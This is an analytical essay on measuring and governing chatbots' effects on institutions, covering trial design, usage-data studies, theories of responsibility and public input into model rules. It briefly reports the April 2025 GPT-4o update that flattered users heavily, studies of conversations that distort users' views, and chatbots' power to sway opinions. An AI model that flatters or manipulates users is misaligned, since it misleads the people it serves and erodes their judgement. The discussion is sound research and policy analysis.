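Suppose a university awards its top grade to the best 200 of 1,000 students. Researchers give a chatbot to a random half of the students. The users write better essays, and 30% of them get the top grade, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers report a benefit of 20 percentage points. The university then gives the chatbot to everybody, and 20% of students get the top grade, as before. The users' extra top grades in the trial had all come from the comparison group. The trial also didn't measure whether a top grade still showed what a student knew.

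Researchers usually deal with this kind of interference by randomising whole schools or towns. They give the chatbot to everyone in some schools and nobody in the others, then compare the schools. The unit has to be large enough to contain most of the interference. The trial of Gemini in Sierra Leone randomised classes, which captures the effects pupils have on others in their class but not competition between classes. If pupils from different schools compete for places at the same sixth-form college, randomising towns would be better than randomising schools.

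Randomising schools is expensive because pupils in the same school tend to resemble one another, so each extra pupil adds less information. Researchers multiply the sample by

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of pupils measured in each school and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between schools. With 100 pupils per school and a *ρ* of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95. The 9,800 pupils per group become about 58,300, in 583 schools, and the whole trial needs more than 1,100 schools. Only a government could easily organise that.

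Researchers can learn more by varying the share of people who get access. For a 2013 study, Bruno Crépon and colleagues examined a French programme that helped young graduates find work. They randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers offered help in each of 235 local labour markets. They could then compare people who got no help in areas where many others did with people in areas where nobody did. The programme's gains came partly at the expense of jobseekers who were not offered help.

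A freelance platform could use the same design to test a cover-letter tool, offering it to no freelancers in some job categories, half in others and all in the rest. If freelancers without the tool got fewer replies in the categories where half had it than in those where nobody did, the difference would be a direct measure of the harm to non-users.

### Who can stop a release

Test results are of little use if nobody has to act on them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Bengio and colleagues cite this as a case where a developer's evaluations reportedly failed to find the problem. OpenAI wrote that May that its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway.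 It has since said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

A review panel at Stanford University shows how people outside a project can have power over it. Ordinary research ethics boards protect the people who take part in a study, and under US rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues described how Stanford had filled this gap with an Ethics and Society Review. Researchers seeking money from one of the university's AI funds must write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines comments on the statement, and the researchers get no money until they have completed the process.

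In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. In surveys and interviews, all of the researchers were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project.

These results are encouraging but rest on what researchers said about a process that controlled their funding. They don't show that the review prevented any harm, which a survey could hardly show. The panel also got its power from the grant, which a company with billions in revenue doesn't need. A company could copy the arrangement by holding back each major version until an outside panel has reviewed it and the managers have answered in writing. Similarly, Wang and colleagues want social scientists inside companies to have real power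 over development and release.

### What conversations can reveal

Once a chatbot is in use, the developer has a record of what people ask it. Reading millions of private conversations would be slow and intrusive, so Anthropic built a system called Clio, which it described in December 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries.
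3. A model gives each group a title and a description, and the system drops groups with too few users.
4. Analysts look at the groups and their sizes instead of the conversations.

When Anthropic applied Clio to a million conversations with Claude, the largest group, about a tenth of them, concerned building websites and apps.

A company could use such a system to count how many people ask for help with cover letters each month, and in which languages. To assess an accumulative harm, an assessor would need both that count and information about what happens to the letters afterwards, which the conversations don't contain. A privacy rule that drops small groups may also hide people who use languages with few speakers.

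In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week, using similar privacy protections. They looked for signs that a conversation could leave users with less control over their own lives, for example by confirming a false belief or making a moral judgement for them. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, and a severe risk that users would hand over important actions, such as writing a message to a partner, in about one in 6,000. At the first rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 cases daily.

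Users tended to rate the risky conversations higher than others, which fits the finding that people prefer flattering advice. A developer that relied on thumbs-up ratings would therefore tend to mistake risky conversations for good ones. The study measured the potential for harm, because the researchers mostly couldn't see what users did afterwards. It also covered only one company's chatbot, and that company decides whether anyone can repeat the study.

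Researchers can spot problems early in public discussion, without a company's help. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where posts about attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on the subject. Researchers can use such posts to choose survey questions, though not to estimate how common a problem is, because people who post on Reddit aren't typical users.

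### Panels, bans and outages

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) compares laboratory tests of AI to clinical lab results, and observations of AI in use to medical case reports. It adds a third kind of evidence, which comes from studies that follow many organisations over time. Wang and colleagues also want such studies but warn that they are costly.

The cheapest way to start tracking is to add questions to an existing panel survey. Understanding Society has interviewed members of the same British households since 2009, so it has records of their lives before ChatGPT that a new study could not go back and collect. But panels lose members. If 85% stay each year, only 44% remain after five years (0.85⁵), and the results will be misleading if heavy chatbot users are more likely to leave.

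Members of a panel also choose whether to use a chatbot, so a change in their lives may have a cause other than the chatbot. Researchers can avoid this problem when something outside people's control cuts off access. The study of Stack Overflow used countries where few people could reach ChatGPT. Another opportunity came in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked there for about four weeks.

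David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing programmers in Italy with others in Europe, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 users, the output of programmers in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. More people in Italy also used tools to get around the block. A later version, with more than 36,000 users and different measures, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

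Researchers got quite different results from the same ban, depending on which programmers and which kind of output they looked at. Basing a policy on any single comparison like this would be unwise. Four weeks is also far too short for a norm to change or a skill to fade.

Outages are shorter still, but their timing is close to random. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down, which suggests that some investors were relying on it. An outage can show what people have stopped doing for themselves, but not whether they would relearn it in a month. Outages are also less informative than they were in 2023, because users can now switch to a rival within seconds.

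### Harms that never become incidents

Volunteers and researchers also collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, draws mostly on press reports. Such collections work well for sudden, visible failures, and developers can use them to avoid repeating others' mistakes. Charlotin's list of invented citations is so useful because each entry is a dated court decision that anyone can look up.

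A slow harm produces no entry in an incident database, and the legal duty to report serious incidents doesn't cover it either. A rising count of incidents can also overstate the growth in harm, because journalists report more failures when readers are worried about AI.

An institution could close part of this gap by deciding in advance what counts as an incident. A court might set its 2022 waiting time as the baseline and require an investigation if it rises by a fifth, whatever the cause. Investigators may well find that budget cuts were to blame, but that would still be better than discovering ten years later that nobody had looked.

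### Data that only the companies hold

Nearly all of these methods work better with information from the companies, which have been publishing less of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators and found that the average score had fallen from 58 to about 40 in a year. The subjects companies disclosed least about included how people use the models and what effects that use has.

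Part of the fall in scores comes from changes to the index, which used new indicators in 2025 and covered some secretive companies for the first time. But most of the companies that Wan and colleagues had also scored in 2024 did worse, including OpenAI, which lost 14 points. Some companies had stopped publishing information they used to publish.

Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, expects voluntary access for researchers to fail, as it did with social media. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024. Belli co-founded Twitter's ethics team and later worked on the Digital Services Act's legally binding rules for data access, so he has inside experience of both voluntary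 and mandatory access.

Chatbots are harder for outsiders to study than social media, because only the user and the company can see a conversation. Researchers can ask users to donate their chat histories, but this is slow, and people with embarrassing chats will presumably decline. Belli would prefer a system like EU food law, which defines what "safe" means and has public inspectors take their own samples.

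Companies have good reasons not to hand over conversations, which may reveal a user's illness or an employer's secrets, but researchers could often work without them. Bengio and colleagues describe secure arrangements for testing models in which the evaluator never sees the model's inner workings and the developer never learns exactly which tests the evaluator ran. A similar arrangement could work for usage data. A researcher would submit a question, a program would run inside the company's systems, and the researcher would receive only totals.

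A chatbot company could publish some of the most useful data without revealing any conversations. Each quarter, it could release monthly counts of cover-letter requests in each country and the dates of changes to the model. A researcher could combine these with a hiring platform's records to check whether replies to newcomers fell when the letters improved.

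## Deciding who sets the rules and who repairs the damage

Suppose a researcher finds that newcomers on a hiring platform get fewer replies when chatbots write better cover letters. She has measured a harm, but she can't determine from her data whether employers should rely on letters again or who should pay for whatever replaces them. People have to decide these questions, and they disagree about who should do so.

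### Responsibility without a culprit

"Chatbot companies are responsible for what happened to the newcomers" could mean that they caused it, that they deserve blame for it, or that they should help put it right. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, 2023) recommends separating who is responsible, in what sense, and for what. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young made a similar distinction when she argued that people can have a duty to put an injustice right without being to blame for it.

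Young's main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) is the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer, which dealt with a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many small factories and people sewing at home. A factory manager who has workers beaten is guilty in the ordinary sense. But the low pay and long hours also come from competition among thousands of firms and from shoppers who like cheap clothes, and nobody can trace one worker's 14-hour day to one shopper. Young calls the ordinary way of assigning responsibility the liability model and calls her own the social connection model.

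| | Liability | Social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Particular people or firms, which tends to clear everyone else | Everyone whose actions feed the process, even if some are also guilty |
| What went wrong | Something departed from a normal, acceptable situation | The normal situation may itself be unjust |
| Time | Mostly the past | Mostly the future |
| How people share it | Each answers for their own act | Nobody can isolate their own part |
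| How they meet it | Punishment or compensation | Joining others to change the process |

Young wants to keep liability for the cases it fits. A lawyer who files an invented judgment has done something wrong, and a judge can fine him. It is harder to find a wrongdoer on the freelance platform. The freelancers who used its AI tool were looking for work, the platform gave them something useful, and employers sensibly turned to past work when cover letters became less informative. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) describes the same possibility for decision-making algorithms, where a causal chain can produce injustice although nobody in it is blameworthy or liable.

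Young's social connection model applies only to structural injustices, which put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while others gain. That might describe the situation of newcomers who can't get a first job because they have no past work, but probably not that of employers who learn less from cover letters.

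In her later work, Young proposed four things to consider when deciding how much someone should do about an injustice. McKeown (2022), in *Responsibility*, summarises them as power to change the injustice, privilege (how much one benefits from it), interest in ending it, and collective ability (belonging to an organisation that could act).

Developers have the most power and privilege. They choose the defaults, know when a model has changed, and earn money from subscribers. But competition limits what each can do alone.

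Organisations that deploy a model have less power over the model itself but more over how people use it. The freelance platform could change its tool, and it has the records that would show who lost out. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that the EU's rules for high-risk AI already trace an action from provider to deployer to overseer. A deployer must use the system as instructed and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. Most everyday uses of a chatbot fall outside those rules.

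A single user has almost no power, though a students' union or a professional association has some. Young also assigns victims some responsibility. Sweatshop workers know their own conditions best, and employers' monitoring schemes that leave them out often fail. By the same reasoning, newcomers should help design whatever replaces the cover letter, though this does not mean they are to blame for its decline.

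Governments can bind all competitors to the same rules. Young notes that labour standards let a decent employer pay properly without being undercut. Similarly, if a law made every chatbot company publish figures on its wider effects, a company would not look worse than its rivals just for being honest about them.

### Does sharing responsibility let the powerful off?

If everyone is responsible, a company can always blame everyone else. Young did say that power affects how much responsibility a person has, but in 2005 she left the question of how much for later work. McKeown thinks Young neglected states and multinational companies, which can often change an unjust structure but fail to, and may lobby to keep it.

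McKeown (2024), in *What Is Structural Injustice?*, sorts injustices by what the powerful could have done. In a *pure* case, everybody is so constrained that they can hardly avoid taking part, and nobody intends the result. In an *avoidable* case, somebody could foresee and prevent the result but doesn't. In a *deliberate* case, powerful people keep the injustice going because they profit from it. McKeown doubts that there are any pure cases, though climate change might be one.

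In McKeown's terms, the spread of chatbot-written essays in December 2022 was fairly close to a pure case, although OpenAI could have warned universities. By 2026 the damage is mostly avoidable, because universities know about the problem and can supervise exams. McKeown's categories can therefore count against universities as well as AI companies. Flattery would count as deliberate if a company found that it made users less willing to apologise and kept it because flattered users come back more often. Nobody has shown that a company has done this, and OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update within days.

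In *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, Barry and Macdonald reply to Young differently, arguing that she gave up on liability too early. She assumed that people are liable only if the harm would have been smaller without their act. But if ten people push a rock downhill onto a car, and any five could have done it, all ten can still be liable. Barry and Macdonald would ask instead whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and avoided it without great cost. What it could have foreseen includes what it could have found out with reasonable effort. Clothing companies used to say they couldn't know what happened in their subcontractors' factories, and campaigners answered that they should build systems to find out. By that standard, a chatbot company that has never asked a hiring platform what happens to cover letters can't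 use ignorance as an excuse.

Young also worried that people who feel blamed become defensive and look for someone else to blame. Barry and Macdonald answer that blaming Nike helped bring ordinary shoppers into the campaign against sweatshops. Pressure on individual companies also pushed some into joint schemes such as the Fair Labor Association.

The extended version of liability seems to fit developers better, because they can investigate and change their products, while Young's model seems to fit users better, because they can do neither alone. A developer interviewed in 2021 for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) came close to combining the two. She thought that responsibility for AI's biases didn't necessarily lie with any specific group, but that only developers who knew the data could remove them. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes a similar position on the tests that companies use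 to rank their models. It assigns a greater share of responsibility to well-funded laboratories, because they have more capacity to fix the problems, and spreads the rest across the field.

Neither model fully explains why a bystander should act. Gunnemyr (2020) argues in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. A national statistics office, for example, did nothing to devalue cover letters, but it may be the only body that can measure the effect across a whole economy. In such cases it makes more sense to assign the task to whoever is able to do it and decide separately who pays.

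### Letting the public write a chatbot's rules

A company that accepts responsibility for its chatbot's effect on manners still has to choose which manners to encourage. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues warned that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate such decisions in "an engineering elite". Siddarth later co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that worked with Anthropic to let members of the public write the rules for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

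The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, though the survey company's tools didn't let them include race. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data. The filter is understandable, but it may have excluded many people who are affected by chatbots without using them, since only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023.

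Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements, and everyone had to vote on 30 (or on all of them, if there were fewer) before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and anything they thought irrelevant, 275 statements remained.

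To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into groups who voted alike and gave each statement a score:

group-aware consensus = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × …

The participants fell into two groups. Suppose one group contains 70% of the participants, and 95% of that group agree with a statement, but only 40% of the other group do. Nearly four in five participants agree with it overall, yet it scores only 0.38. The researchers kept statements scoring at least 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in both groups. They chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

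They then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In this kind of training, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developer uses those choices to train the chatbot. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the random seed.

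#### What changed in the model

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school maths (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' harmlessness scores differed by 22 points, which means the higher-scoring model would win about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely significant, and it is unclear which model did better because the paper labels the scale "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another.

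The public model also explained why scientists accept that the moon landing happened, while the other model declined to answer. But the public model more often refused to give an opinion on political questions.

This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It doesn't show that the model follows each principle, which the researchers had no direct way to measure. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

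The format matters more for societal harms, because a rule that begins "Choose the response that…" can only concern one answer at a time. Participants could ask for honesty or kindness, but no rule in this format could have expressed a wish for degrees to keep their meaning. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) partly addresses this by having the public choose the objectives and experts write the rules that serve them, but the rules still apply to single answers.

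### Deliberation and repeated surveys

Polis participants vote on each other's statements but don't discuss them. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get closer to a discussion in an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, with a system they named the Habermas Machine:

1. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
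2. A language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them.
3. The members read the draft with the best predicted support and criticise it.
4. The language model revises the statement, and the members vote again.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. The human mediators were not professionals, so a skilled one might have beaten the AI. The system also didn't check facts, and a group can agree on something false. Another worry is that the mediator comes from a company with a stake in many questions about AI. Chatbots can shift people's opinions, so anyone who uses one as a mediator should check whether its drafts favor one side.

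The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues are simpler and have a wider reach. Every few months, about a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI, write their own views and vote on other people's. Because the exercise is repeated, it could show whether people's expectations of each other are changing, for example whether fewer people expect friends to confide in them. However, only people who answer online surveys take part, which excludes those without internet access.

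In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers to contested requests, and had compared their judgements with its Model Spec. It changed the Spec on some of the points where the two differed and declined to on others.

### Objections to public input

**The organiser chooses the question.** Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they made many decisions, from the opening statements to the cut-off. For example, they removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity because their model could not do so. Some chatbots can now send messages, so the proposal would be a real choice today. Letting participants add statements helps, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should release the model or whether schools should use it. An independent body could set the agenda instead, and a company could publish every statement it removed.

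**Nobody has to act on the answers.** Anthropic adopted a principle on disability from the experiment when it released Claude 3 in 2024, but it could have ignored all the principles. *The Benchmark Trap* uses Young's term "powerlessness" for participation without authority over its terms, which fits this arrangement. The German-speaking region of Belgium has partly solved this problem in government. A permanent citizens' council chooses topics for citizens' assemblies, and the regional parliament must respond to their recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. A chatbot company could promise to do the same, and a law could enforce that promise.

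Companies have a legitimate reason to keep a veto. A thousand people who spend an hour on a website may support a rule that turns out to be dangerous or impossible to follow. That risk justifies rejecting a recommendation, as long as the company says it has done so and explains why.

**Majorities can outvote minorities.** *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the collective constitution as a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair, because under the scoring method a large majority could not pass a statement that either of the two groups opposed. But the method protects only groups that the software detects from their votes. If 5% of each group object to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.95², or about 0.90, and passes easily, even if it affects that 5% the most. A minority that makes up 0.5% of the population would have about five members in the whole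 sample.

A company that wants to know how its chatbot affects a small language therefore has to ask that language's speakers separately, and give their answer more weight than it would get from their numbers alone. Tessler and colleagues found that successful group statements incorporated dissenting views while respecting the majority position. That is encouraging for dissenters in the group, but it doesn't help people outside it.

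Public input seems most useful for choosing a chatbot's defaults, such as how readily it takes a user's side in a quarrel. It is a poor way to run other people's institutions, because a representative sample of Americans, for example, has no special claim to decide how a Welsh university should examine its students.

### Three ways to repair an institution

Institutions can rewrite their own rules, as courts have done by penalising false citations and universities by supervising more exams. They know what their checks are for, and they don't need to prove that a particular company caused the problem. But they bear the burden of making the change, and may put it off as long as the delay harms someone else.

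The cost need not be enormous. In the earlier law faculty example, oral exams for 300 students took 50 more staff hours than essays, or ten more minutes per student. If a country's universities switched from essays to oral exams for a million students with five assessments a year, they would need about 833,000 extra staff hours. At £40 an hour, that would cost about £33 million a year.

#### Making developers pay

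Ordinary liability works when someone with a recognised right suffers a definite loss. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 American lawsuits over the use of copyrighted work to train AI, including eight in which he represents the plaintiffs. Authors can sue because they own the copyright in their work, but a university has no comparable right to informative essays.

Barry and Macdonald describe a form of liability that could reach further. Under *network share liability*, proposed by the legal scholar Gunther Teubner, everyone in a network pays according to their share of it when the network clearly caused damage but nobody can trace that damage to one member. Applied to the £33 million,

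company's payment = total cost × company's share of students' chatbot use

so a company with 60% of that use would pay about £20 million. A government could collect the same sum as a levy without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, which seems fairer, since most of the students used the chatbots honestly.

Such a levy would miss developers whose models people run on their own computers, because nobody can count how often those models are used. Companies would pass some of the cost on to users, and they could fairly ask for a reduction where chatbots save an institution money. A levy based on use also gives developers no reason to make their chatbots less harmful, whereas liability for avoidable harm does.

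Teubner also suggested making every member of a network legally responsible for coordinating with the others. For chatbots, that could mean a duty to publish usage figures in a common format.

#### Building public capacity

Public bodies can fund what no single institution will, such as studies that follow the same households for decades, staff with expertise in education as well as cybersecurity, and supervised exams at poorer colleges. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for work of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They regard AI as transformative but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They call institutions "an important source of stability" that also needs serious reform, and they describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

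Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to fit the technology around them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think the next step is to ask how to make testing faster and more efficient, rather than only pointing out the delay. Employers taking the same approach to hiring would accept that letters no longer separate good applicants from bad, and would look for a cheap test that does instead of trying to save the letter.

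Their article announces a new research organisation and sets out a general direction more clearly than the details. Public capacity also takes years to build, as the slow hiring at the EU's AI Office shows.

### Adapting or slowing down

Some people think that institutions can't reform quickly enough and that developers should slow down. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that governance and research on keeping AI under control are too urgent for us to assume that AI will behave like earlier technologies. It responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. In *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, Parekh (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that governments are falling behind, and describes their response so far as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting".

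The history of chatbots gives this view some support. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that hospitals and companies adopt AI slowly, but students can adopt it in an evening. Much of the damage to institutions happens because individuals change faster than organisations do.

Slowing the release of new models does little about harms that existing models already cause, such as the essay's loss of value. It would help more with abilities that no public chatbot has yet. If developers release a new model every three months and a university revises its rules once a year, each set of rules has to cover four models. Delaying one release by 90 days would help only if the university used the time to prepare. A rule that works whatever the model can do, such as requiring supervised exams, helps more, though not every institution can find one.

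Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and object only when preserving the status quo becomes the aim. So the two sides disagree less about institutional harm than they appear to. Their larger disagreement is about catastrophe, which evidence about essays can't settle. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill millions of people has a reason to slow it down whatever happens to universities.

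### Which remedy fits which gap

| Gap | Best first step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A check has stopped working, and the institution can replace it | The institution changes its own rules | It may not notice, or may prefer to wait |
| A particular person suffers a definite loss | Liability for the developer or deployer | Many victims can't afford to sue |
| Honest use by many people imposes costs on others | A levy on developers, spent on the replacement | Somebody has to estimate the cost and each company's share |
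| Nobody can measure the effect | A legal duty to share data, and public statisticians to use it | It takes years |
| A norm is weakening, and no organisation is in charge of it | The developer changes a default after consulting the public | People may use a different chatbot |
| A new ability could overwhelm a check before anyone can replace it | Advance notice and a slower release | Rivals may not wait |

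Many cases need more than one of these. A court with a growing queue of chatbot-written claims could introduce a simpler form quickly and cheaply. If the claims are justified, the court also needs more staff, which only the government can provide. Fining the litigants would shorten the queue, but it would punish people for using their rights.

The freelance platform should probably act first, because it introduced the tool and earns money from the hiring. It could pay for short trial jobs for newcomers, at about £40 each in the earlier example, and check whether their reply rate recovers. If newcomers also lose out on platforms that never offered such a tool, because applicants bring their own chatbots, the case for charging developers becomes much stronger.
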